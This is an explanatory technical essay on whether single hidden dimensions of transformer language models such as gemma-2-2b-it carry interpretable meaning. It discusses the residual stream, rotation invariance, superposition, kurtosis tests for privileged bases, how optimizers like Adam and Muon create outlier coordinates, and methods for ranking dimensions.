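# Reading meaning from single hidden dimensions in transformer language models

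## What a hidden dimension is and why its meaning is disputed

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. The model computes in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds one list of numbers for every token. In gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google with 26 layers, the list has 2,304 entries, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). Each position in the list is a hidden dimension, and the number a token has there is the dimension's activation for that token.

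Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside neural networks represent, disagree about whether a single hidden dimension can mean anything by itself. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, think that some can. They describe dimension 1046 of gemma-2-2b-it as responding to mathematical terms and symbols, and dimension 2106 as responding to cell biology terms such as "ATP". According to an older, opposing argument based on the design of transformers, the axes along which the model lists its numbers are nearly arbitrary, and one could swap them for others without changing anything the model does.

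### The residual stream

The model begins by looking up each token in an embedding matrix, a table that holds one list of numbers for every word in its vocabulary. That list is the token's starting vector, and the layers then change it by addition. A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward block) works on each token separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

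```
r(i) = r(i-1) + a(i) + m(i)
new state = old state + attention output + MLP output
```

The MLP block takes as its input the sum of the old state and the attention output, which the compact form doesn't show. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit by writing the update as two steps.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. Each block reads from it and adds a result to it, and a later block can erase an earlier result only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Addition works entry by entry, so entry 1046 at layer 5 and entry 1046 at layer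 20 belong to the same running total. This is why it makes sense to speak of one dimension across all layers.

Most current models normalise a vector before a block reads it. Gemma-2 models also normalise each block's output, as *Gemma 2* (2024) describes. The operation is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. For Gemma-2, the a and m in the update rule must therefore be the outputs after this second normalisation. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a check of the sum had a median relative error of 0.94 with raw block outputs and 8 × 10⁻⁸ with normalised outputs.

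### Two things called neurons

Inside the MLP block, a matrix W_in first turns the stream vector into a longer list, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function g then acts on each entry of that list separately. A second matrix, W_out, brings the result back to the width of the stream:

```
m = W_out · g(W_in · x)
```

The entries of g's output are the MLP neurons. Each neuron has its own column in W_out, with one entry per hidden dimension, and the block's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. So an MLP neuron exists in one layer and writes to all the hidden dimensions, while a hidden dimension runs through every layer and receives contributions from all the neurons in each.

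The literature often uses "neuron" for both MLP neurons and hidden dimensions. *TopK Language Models* (2025) defines its neuron index as the hidden-dimension index, and *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) opens with the question "which neuron is this?" when it means coordinates of the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, use "neuron" only for values that come directly out of an entrywise nonlinearity, and "unit" or "dimension" for everything else. A reader who misses the difference will apply evidence about MLP neurons to hidden dimensions, where it may not hold. Arora and colleagues point out a similar confusion within the MLP block, where earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features treated the block's output, after W_out, as the "neurons", although the neurons proper are the values before W_out.

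### The rotation argument

Each number that a block receives from the stream is a weighted sum of all the stream's entries, and the block adds each result back across all of them, so no block picks out a single entry. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues concluded that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would give the same model.

Let R be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, and let Rᵀ be the matrix that turns them back.

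- Replace every stream vector x with Rx.
- Replace every matrix that reads the stream, such as W_in, with W_in Rᵀ. The block then receives W_in Rᵀ R x, which equals W_in x, exactly what it received before.
- Replace every matrix that writes to the stream, such as W_out, with R W_out. What the block adds is now a rotated version of what it used to add, and a sum of rotated vectors is the rotated sum.

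The embedding matrix writes to the hidden state, and the unembedding matrix reads from it. *ARO* (2026) stresses that all matrices that write to or read from the hidden state must share the same R. The new model then gives every word the same score as the old one, although the number at each hidden dimension has changed.

Normalisation between the stream and the reading matrices can complicate a rotation. Dividing by the root mean square is unaffected, because a rotation preserves a vector's length, but the gains interfere because they multiply each coordinate separately. *QuaRot* (2024) therefore absorbs the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite such a model in an equivalent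 RMSNorm form by moving the subtraction into the adjacent matrices.

This also works in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a transformer with a single gain shared by all coordinates, then multiplied its matrices by a random rotation or that rotation's inverse. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly on average from about 3.02, but by less than it varies between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The compression methods *QuaRot* and *DartQuant* (2025) also rotate the stream, to make its values easier to store as low-precision numbers.

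Sweeney qualifies this argument by showing that if the gains are kept as separate stored numbers, the coordinates can no longer be rotated freely, only reordered and flipped in sign. This holds as long as no two coordinates have identical gains at every normalisation, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public checkpoints. Because reordering and sign flips are still possible, coordinate 17 in one checkpoint can match coordinate 203, with its sign flipped, in another that computes the same function. Random changes of this kind moved the output scores of seven models by at most 1.28 × 10⁻⁴. A name like "dimension 1046" therefore identifies a coordinate only within a particular set of weights. Fine-tuning usually preserves the numbering, though, and descendants of a common base model in the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families kept between 96.2% and 100% of their coordinates in place.

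The restriction to reordering and sign flips gives only weak support for reading meaning from single coordinates, even though these changes keep each axis an axis. Absorbing the gains does not change what the model computes, so the restriction comes from how the weights are stored.

Gemma-2 is a slightly harder case because of its second normalisation, whose gains multiply each entry just before the result joins the stream. No weight matrix comes in between to absorb the gains, so a rotated Gemma-2 would need an extra matrix at that point in every block. Its architecture therefore distinguishes the axes in a way that most transformers' architectures do not. The effect is probably weak, because multiplying each entry by a constant does little to favour representing a concept in one entry rather than in a mixture of several.

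### Why an MLP neuron is different

Inside the MLP block, the same kind of rotation changes the output. For example, if g is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, two neurons with inputs 4 and −4 output (4, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees before applying g gives (5.66, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (4, −4) instead of (4, 0). Reordering the neurons is harmless because it does not mix their values.

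Gemma-2 uses a gated variant, in which the block applies a nonlinearity to one list and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a second list. This also works on each neuron separately, which limits compression methods too. *DartQuant* rotates the values that enter W_out. The inverse of this rotation merges into W_out without adding computation, but the rotation itself comes right after the nonlinearity and has no weight matrix to merge into.

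In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a layer has a privileged basis when something about the architecture makes its coordinate axes special and so encourages the model to align what it represents with them. MLP layers are their example of a layer with a privileged basis, and the residual stream is their example of one without. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a single coordinate of the stream is interpretable. A privileged basis is necessary for individual coordinates to be interpretable, but it doesn't guarantee that they are. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons.

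### What one coordinate can hide

In a simplified example, the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the model represents two concepts in it. Mathematics lies along (1, 1)/√2 and biology along (1, −1)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives each vector a length of 1. A token with mathematics at strength 4 has the vector (2.83, 2.83), and a token with biology at strength 4 has (2.83, −2.83).

| Content of the token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Along mathematics | Along biology |
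|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics at 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4 | 0 |
| Biology at 4 | 2.83 | −2.83 | 0 | 4 |
| Both at 4 | 5.66 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Coordinate 1 is 2.83 for both mathematics and biology, so it does not distinguish them. Coordinate 2 separates them by sign, but it is zero when neither concept is present and also when both are. The last two columns avoid both problems. Each is a sum of the coordinates multiplied by fixed weights, which are 0.707 and 0.707 for mathematics and 0.707 and −0.707 for biology. Such a weighted combination is called a direction. A single hidden dimension is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

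In this example, mathematics and biology are features, meaning properties that the model represents. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property a human could understand, and any property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network. They preferred the last, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction and that the features present in a token add up, as they do in the table. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah treats these as two separate claims and allows that some features may occupy several dimensions. For instance, if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week might be better understood as one continuous shape than as seven separate directions.

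Coordinate 1 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated concepts. An investigator who looked only at mathematics texts would mistake it for a mathematics detector. In this case the problem is entirely due to the choice of axes, since rotating them by 45 degrees would give each concept its own coordinate.

Superposition is a worse problem. It occurs when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. If a third concept, law, lies along (1, 0), a token with law at strength 4 also scores 2.83 along both the mathematics and biology directions. Law at strength 5.66 produces the vector (5.66, 0), the same as mathematics and biology together. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular axes. People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably. The LessWrong post objects to this because polysemanticity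 is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation of it.

A network can tolerate such collisions when they are rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Large models have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but they also have more to store. *A Mathematical Framework* counts 100 neurons in the earlier layers for every dimension of the residual stream halfway through a 50-layer transformer.

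If features lie along arbitrary directions, each contributes on average about 1/√d of its strength to any one of d coordinates, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah note. For gemma-2-2b-it, √d is 48, so a concept at strength 48 would shift a typical hidden dimension by about 1. That dimension would carry similar traces of many other concepts, so reading it alone should yield no clear meaning.

### The case for reading coordinates anyway

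Roh and colleagues report single dimensions that are much easier to interpret than a mixture of unrelated concepts would be, and the rotation argument does not prove them wrong. It shows only that a transformer's design gives a concept no strong reason to align with a single dimension. Training might still produce that alignment. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah wrote their paper because certain coordinates in trained transformers take extreme values that the theory did not predict.

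Reading single dimensions is appealing largely because it requires no training. Finding a direction normally means training a probe, which is a small classifier fitted to the model's activations, or a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite hidden vectors as sums of a few directions. Roh and colleagues instead rank the dimensions by average magnitude on texts from one subject and look at the tokens on which the top-ranked ones are highest. This method also avoids approximation error. Arora and colleagues make a similar argument for MLP neurons, observing that learned features reproduce the original model imperfectly and leave a remainder that nobody can interpret. A hidden dimension is part of the model, so it has no such remainder, but this is not evidence that the dimension means anything.

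Suppose that someone released a rotated copy of gemma-2-2b-it, with the extra matrices it needs. It would answer every question as the original does. Whatever dimension 1046 tracks would still be in there, but along a direction spread over all 2,304 coordinates, and the ranking would turn up other dimensions or nothing of interest. The claim that dimension 1046 responds to mathematics is therefore a claim about where training happened to leave something in one set of weights, and only measurements on those weights can support it. An investigator who wants to make such a claim has to answer several questions, roughly in this order:

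1. Has training made the coordinates of the stream special, given that the architecture mostly does not?
2. Which of the thousands of dimensions deserve a look, and by what measure?
3. A dimension has a separate value at every layer. How should one combine them into a single number per token?
4. On which tokens is that number highest, and what do those tokens have in common?
5. Could the extreme values serve a purpose that has nothing to do with the topic of the text?
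6. Does the reading hold up on other texts, and is it any better than what a random direction would give?
7. Does changing the dimension change the model's output in the way the reading predicts?
8. Would some other unit, such as an MLP neuron or a learned feature, do the job better?

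## Whether training makes single coordinates special

If the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, a token's activations should have much the same statistics in any choice of axes. An investigator can test this without reading any tokens. Elhage and colleagues did so in their 2023 work on privileged bases, after Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Features that lie along arbitrary directions should not produce this pattern.

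They first reproduced the pattern in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 hidden dimensions. They ran it on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each and counted, at every layer, the dimensions whose values ever went above 6 or below −6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such dimensions, and the number grew with depth. The threshold of 6 suited this model but might not suit another, so they looked for a measure that needs no threshold.

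### The kurtosis test

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, meaning how much of its spread comes from rare extreme values. For one token's vector x at one layer, with d entries whose mean is μ, it is

```
kurtosis(x) = average of (x_j − μ)⁴ / [average of (x_j − μ)²]²
(both averages run over the d coordinates)
```

The fourth power lets extreme entries dominate the numerator. Dividing removes the overall scale, so doubling every entry leaves the kurtosis unchanged. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3, and some papers subtract 3 and report the result as "excess kurtosis".

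Elhage and colleagues argue that a vector with no preferred axes should also score about 3. Drawing every entry from the same normal distribution and rescaling the result to length 1 produces a random direction, because such draws spread equally in all directions. If a model gives each feature a random direction, the entries of that direction therefore look like normal draws. A token's vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a strength, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal. One token gives a noisy estimate, so they averaged over many tokens.

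The hidden vectors of gemma-2-2b-it have 2,304 entries. If 2,303 of them were drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the other were 50, the kurtosis would be about 620. A random rotation would spread the 50 over all the coordinates, contributing about 1 to each, and the kurtosis would fall to about 3. Measuring the same activations again after a fixed random rotation can therefore serve as a control. In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after rotation.

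The second result was almost mathematically certain. A random rotation is equally likely to send a vector to any point at the same distance from the origin. Ignoring a small correction for the mean, the expected kurtosis of such a point is 3d/(d + 2), or 2.995 for 1,280 dimensions, whatever the starting vector. The control is still worth running because it confirms that the high score comes from the original axes and not from a mistake in the code.

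A high score shows that the axes are special, but they can also be special when the score is 3. Features whose strengths followed a normal distribution would give that score, although Elhage and colleagues think this unlikely because they expect most features to be absent from most tokens. The test also misses moderate effects. If the one large entry in the example were 5 instead of 50, the kurtosis would be only about 3.2. A dimension that reached five times the usual size only on mathematical terms would barely change an average taken over ordinary text. So the test can justify looking at coordinates in gemma-2-2b-it, but it cannot confirm or rule out Roh and colleagues' claim about dimension 1046.

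Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) computes the root mean square of each coordinate over many tokens, then applies a similar ratio to those d numbers without subtracting their mean. The result is 1 when all d numbers are equal and d when all but one are zero.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

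Normalisation was an obvious possible reason why the 200-million-parameter model's axes were special, since LayerNorm's separate gains and its subtraction of the mean both depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that has one gain for the whole vector and doesn't subtract the mean, then retrained the model. It performed as well as before, and its activations had tails that were as heavy or slightly heavier, so outliers can appear without separate gains.

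Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and lose accuracy when they add a large number to a small one, so Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues rotated a finished model and its loss barely changed, which is evidence against this explanation for a model in use. But rounding might still matter during training, when the model's weights change in response to gradients, which also vary widely in size.

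To test that, they trained two more models with rotations built in from the start, which don't limit what either model can compute. In the "shared rotation" model, every block reads the stream through the same fixed random rotation and writes to it through the inverse rotation. All the blocks therefore compute in one set of axes, while the stream stores its sums in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers share axes.

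| Model | Kurtosis of the stored stream | Kurtosis at the MLP input, after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | No rotation to apply |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

Both rotated models learned as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to work. If rounding were the reason such axes form, forcing the layers to work in unrelated axes should have noticeably harmed learning. The shared-rotation model is the most informative of the three because its outliers appeared in the axes of the blocks' weight matrices, not in those of the stream that sums the blocks' outputs. With independent rotations, the outliers almost vanished, which suggests that a single layer has only a small effect and that many layers must reinforce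 one another along the same axes to produce them.

Elhage and colleagues said the strongest remaining candidate explanation was the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. They used Adam, which treats each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are written. They said they had not proved that the optimizer was the cause.

### How Adam depends on the axes

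The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the weights along the gradient g, the list of numbers that says how the loss responds to each weight. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and divides one by the root of the other:

```
SGD:   change = −η · g
Adam:  change = −η · m / (√v + ε)      (separately for every weight)
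```

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient, once Adam has corrected for starting the averages at zero. Leaving out η and the minus sign, a gradient of (4, 1) gives the step (1, 1). If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.12, 3.54), Adam again steps by (1, 1), and rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0). So rotating the coordinates used for the weights changes the direction Adam moves the model, even on the same data. SGD would step by (4, 1) in the original coordinates in both cases, a property called rotational equivariance.

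Features can line up with the axes under SGD, but SGD does not favor this, and very few directions in a thousand-dimensional space lie close to an axis.

The most direct test is to train the same architecture with Adam and with SGD. SGD needs roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but a transformer with 12 million parameters is small enough to make this practical. On TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, a model of this size trained with Adam ended with an excess kurtosis above 100 and visible outlier coordinates. An identical model trained using SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) had an excess kurtosis of about 0 throughout training.

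Because SGD learns so slowly, one could still suspect that the outliers come from fast training in general. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, addressed this with an optimizer they call OrthoAdam. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, does all of Adam's averaging and dividing there, and rotates the resulting step back. It adapts its steps as Adam does, but in axes that have nothing to do with those of the weights. They compared it with other optimizers on GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters:

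| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the average m) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD runs lasted eight times as long as the others. OrthoAdam brought the kurtosis down to 3 without the extra training, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, barely changed. This is stronger evidence than the SGD comparison that Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes causes the high kurtosis, because OrthoAdam changes almost nothing else about Adam.

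### Why the optimizer is only part of the cause

All five of those models had one gain for the whole vector and a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but gave each coordinate its own gain again, the kurtosis rose to 380.9. With the standard softmax, it rose to 323.0. The reasons for that second rise involve the first token of a text and belong with the discussion of other extreme activations.

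The first of these results changes how one should read the earlier work on normalisation. Outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains, because Adam still produced them. They also remained when Kaul and colleagues removed Adam's dependence on the axes, because the gains still produced them. Either cause was enough on its own in these models, so an experiment that removes only one at a time will wrongly suggest that neither is a cause.

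He and colleagues also found that architecture and optimizer interact in producing outliers. Outliers appeared with every kind of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned parameters, which had the highest kurtosis. Removing the standard normalisation layers and stabilising training by other means reduced the outliers sharply. In 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, kurtosis on their scale averaged over 600 across layers with the usual design and peaked below 10 with theirs. Switching the optimizer to SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes computed from the gradients, also reduced outliers in the usual design. In a 125-million-parameter model, this lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved predictions. A lower learning rate also reduced outliers, as did a larger ε, which makes Adam's division matter less.

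No one has a complete account of how Adam's arithmetic produces outliers, but He and colleagues derive an identity that explains part of it. Write the activations of n tokens as a table with n rows and d columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then, with their version of kurtosis,

```
n²·d·kurtosis + Σ (column i · column j)²  =  Σ (row a · row b)²
                over pairs i ≠ j             over all pairs a, b
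```

where the dot between two rows or columns means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. The right side depends only on how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another, and no rotation can change that. If the vectors are all much alike, the right side is large and something on the left has to match it. Either a few columns are very large or many columns vary together, and a rotation trades one for the other. The identity says nothing about which way training will go. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses a similar argument to claim that optimizers with a separate scale for every weight are the worst case for outlier growth, while SOAP spreads the same variation over many channels. Its models compress images, so this is support from a neighbouring field.

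Evidence is also somewhat mixed on whether Adam benefits from its preferred axes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that transformers train worse with Adam after a random rotation of the parameter space. OrthoAdam, which also uses random rotations, showed almost no such penalty. Maes and colleagues also found some structured rotations that preserve or even improve Adam's performance, so the kind of rotation evidently matters. The built-in rotations of Elhage and colleagues do not conflict with either result, because they rotated the residual stream while Adam still worked in the weights' own axes.

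### Muon and other newer optimizers

Nearly all the models in this literature learned with Adam or a close relative, and that is changing. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, an optimizer called Muon is becoming the usual choice for leading models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. It splits the averaged gradient matrix G into a set of output directions U, strengths Σ and input directions V, then sets all the strengths to 1:

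```
G = U Σ Vᵀ   →   step proportional to U Vᵀ
```

Rotating the stream by R turns the gradient G of a matrix that writes to it into RG. The gradient's output directions change from U to RU, so Muon's step changes from UVᵀ to RUVᵀ, which is the old step rotated. Muon therefore has no preferred axes in the sense that Adam does. *ARO* uses one formula to describe SOAP and a simplified Muon as methods that rotate the gradient, apply some rule to it, and rotate the result back.

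One might expect a model trained with Muon to have ordinary coordinates, but it usually won't. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one component at a time. They wanted models that survive quantization, which stores numbers at low precision and works badly when a few values are enormous. Park and colleagues report excess kurtosis, so ordinary axes would score 0:

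| Training set-up | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
| Muon, with an extra matrix next to the embeddings | 703.23 |
| Muon, with a single gain in normalisation | 66.69 |
| Muon, with the single gain and the extra matrix | 0.04 |

The second row is close to normal practice. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers typically pair Muon with Adam for parameters such as embeddings. In the second row, this pairing barely lowered the kurtosis. The embedding matrix has one column for each hidden dimension, so Adam's separate scaling acts directly on the stream's coordinates. The extra matrix mixes those coordinates before they reach the first layer, and a second one does the same in reverse before the unembedding. Only the combination in the last row kept the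 kurtosis near zero throughout training. Park and colleagues then trained that version on a trillion tokens, and it stayed free of outliers.

Before quantization, the outlier-free model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks and the Adam model averaged 41.5. The rotation experiments, on much smaller models, had also suggested that the special axes are a by-product of training and that a model can do the same things without them. However, Park and colleagues tested only one model size and did not compare Muon with SOAP or with Shampoo, an older optimizer that also works on whole matrices.

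Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, compared outliers under six optimizers in models from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They divided the largest absolute entry of each vector by the median absolute entry. Muon gave the lowest ratio, as expected, but Shampoo gave the highest, above AdamW. The Shampoo result counts against the idea that outliers come from treating each weight separately, because Shampoo doesn't do so. It also conflicts with the results of He and colleagues, who found few outliers when they ran a relative of Adam in Shampoo's rotated axes. The studies used different architectures and measures, and either difference could explain the conflict. Vlassis and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate raised the ratio for every optimizer, so any ranking of optimizers by this ratio depends partly on the learning rates used.

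Switching to Muon only for fine-tuning has a smaller and less consistent effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), fine-tuning with Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four of eight benchmarks. A model's optimizer is therefore a poor guide to whether it has special coordinates, so it is better to measure them directly.

### A special axis need not have a meaning

Suppose that the entry of 50 in the earlier example is 50 for every token in every text. The kurtosis is still about 620, so the axis stands out statistically, but the coordinate carries no information about the text because it never changes. Real outlier coordinates are not perfectly constant, but Kaul and colleagues observed that the same ones stood out whatever the input. They hypothesize that these coordinates are an artefact of the optimizer and correspond to no meaningful feature of the text. However, a coordinate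 that is large on every input could still vary by smaller amounts with the content.

The identity from He and colleagues somewhat supports the suspicion. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers (kurtosis peaked above 1,000) also had the most similar vectors across tokens, with an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical direction. Large coordinates in such a layer mostly hold what the tokens have in common, while a topic would have to show up in how they differ.

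*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) observes that researchers have so far described the privileged basis only as a set of anomalous axes, without giving it a functional role. In a post about that work, Guda treats being statistically distinct as the minimum for calling something privileged, and looks for structure with a role in the model's output. Guda chooses as the axis the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. This direction is spread over many coordinates and changes with the prediction, so evidence that it matters is of little use for judging any fixed hidden dimension.

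Evidence also suggests that most of what a model represents lies off the axes, even when some axes are special. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared models of the same architecture from separate training runs, including nine copies of Pythia-70m trained with different random seeds. To a first approximation, the residual streams of two copies differed by a random rotation. If most features sat on single coordinates, matching two copies should mainly have required reordering the coordinates and flipping some signs. He and colleagues found large outliers in Pythia models too, so this family appears to have a few anomalous axes and a great deal of content that is not aligned with the axes.

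We therefore can't tell from a high kurtosis whether a given coordinate responds to anything in particular. Dimension 1046 of gemma-2-2b-it could respond to mathematics without being extreme enough to affect the kurtosis, and a coordinate that dominates the kurtosis could respond to nothing in particular. Coordinates of the second kind make it harder to find meaningful ones by average magnitude, because a coordinate near 50 on every token will have about the same high average on mathematics texts as on recipes.

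## Choosing which dimensions to examine

An investigator can't read the top tokens for all 2,304 dimensions of gemma-2-2b-it in every subject, so they need a shortlist. Roh and colleagues look for dimensions whose removal lowers the model's accuracy, dimensions that behave differently in two subjects, and dimensions with large values. They argue that looking for large values is enough, because it takes little compute and finds most of the dimensions that the compute-heavy search finds.

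### Masking one dimension at a time

The test questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Roh and colleagues drew 100 questions per subject and split them into 50 for identifying dimensions and 50 for evaluation. In the masking search, they set a single dimension to zero at every layer except the input embeddings and had the model answer the 50 evaluation questions. They repeated this for every dimension and every subject, which required about 6.6 million answers from gemma-2-2b-it.

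Within each subject, they ranked the dimensions by accuracy loss, then averaged the loss at each rank across the 57 subjects. The average loss at first place is 14.56 percentage points for gemma-2-2b-it, whose accuracy falls from 56.53% to 41.97%. For Qwen-3-8b, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, it is 51.33 points, from 73.30% to 21.97%. The losses shrink quickly, to a little over 4 points at tenth place for both models.

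MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen-3-8b can no longer do the test at all without the one dimension whose removal lowers its score most. Such a large loss is not evidence that the dimension has anything to do with law or chemistry.

### Comparing two subjects

To find subject-specific dimensions, Roh and colleagues compare high school mathematics with high school biology. They call a dimension active on a question if its value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, and they count how often each dimension is active in each subject. Dimensions 987 and 1046 are active more often in mathematics, and dimensions 682 and 1261 in biology, each by more than 30 percentage points. Even with only 50 questions per subject, a gap of 30 points is at least three standard errors. Chance would produce at most a handful of such gaps among 2,304 dimensions,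 and probably far fewer, since most dimensions are rarely active.

The three-standard-deviation rule comes from *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to normalisation gains in T5, an older family of Google models. The paper flagged a dimension when its gain was more than three standard deviations from the mean gain in that layer. Applying the rule to activations instead means computing the mean and standard deviation over the 2,304 dimensions, so the largest dimensions set the threshold for all the others.

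In high school biology, the largest dimension of gemma-2-2b-it has an average magnitude of 115.16, while the average over all dimensions is 1.17. That one dimension raises the standard deviation to at least 115/√2304, or about 2.4, so any other dimension has to be about 7 away from the mean to count as active. The tenth-largest dimension averages 10.97 and the fiftieth only 2.95. On these averages, more than a few dozen dimensions can rarely meet this threshold, and a dimension that moved from 1 in biology to 4 in mathematics would not count as active in either subject. Median-based definitions of outliers avoid this problem because a few huge values barely change the median.

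Dimensions can be chosen by contrast without setting a threshold. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) looks for dimensions that control which language a model writes in. One version of its method takes 50 English sentences and their translations, averages the last layer's vectors over each set, and keeps the 400 dimensions with the largest absolute difference. Another version needs only the non-English sentences and compares a middle layer with the last one. In Llama2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the two versions agree on 77.6% of their top 50 dimensions but only 44.6% of their top 400, so the choice of baseline affects the strongest candidates less than the rest. Ranking by raw difference also favours dimensions with large values, since a change from 100 to 110 outranks a change from 0 to 8.

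### Ranking by average size

The method that Roh and colleagues recommend needs no masking and no second subject. It gives each dimension j an importance score from the 50 identification questions in one subject:

```
s_j = (1/L) Σ_l (1/N) Σ_n | (1/T) Σ_t h(l, t, j, n) |

h(l, t, j, n) = activation of dimension j at layer l, token t, question n
L layers, N questions, T tokens in the question
```

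The innermost step averages the dimension over the tokens of one question at one layer. The vertical bars then remove the sign of that average, and the two outer steps average the results over questions and layers. The order of these steps affects which dimensions score high, as an invented example with one layer and two texts of four tokens shows:

| Dimension | Values in text 1 | Values in text 2 | Token averages | s |
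|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| B | −6, −6, −2, −2 | −5, −3, −3, −1 | −4 and −3 | 3.5 |
| C | 8, −8, 8, −8 | 8, 8, −8, −8 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 12, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3 and 1 | 2 |

Dimension A ranks first, although its value never changes. Dimension B also ranks high, although its values are never positive. Dimension C ranks last because its positive and negative values cancel in the average before the absolute value is taken. Dimension D behaves most like a detector, since it is active on only one token per text, but the inactive tokens lower its average.

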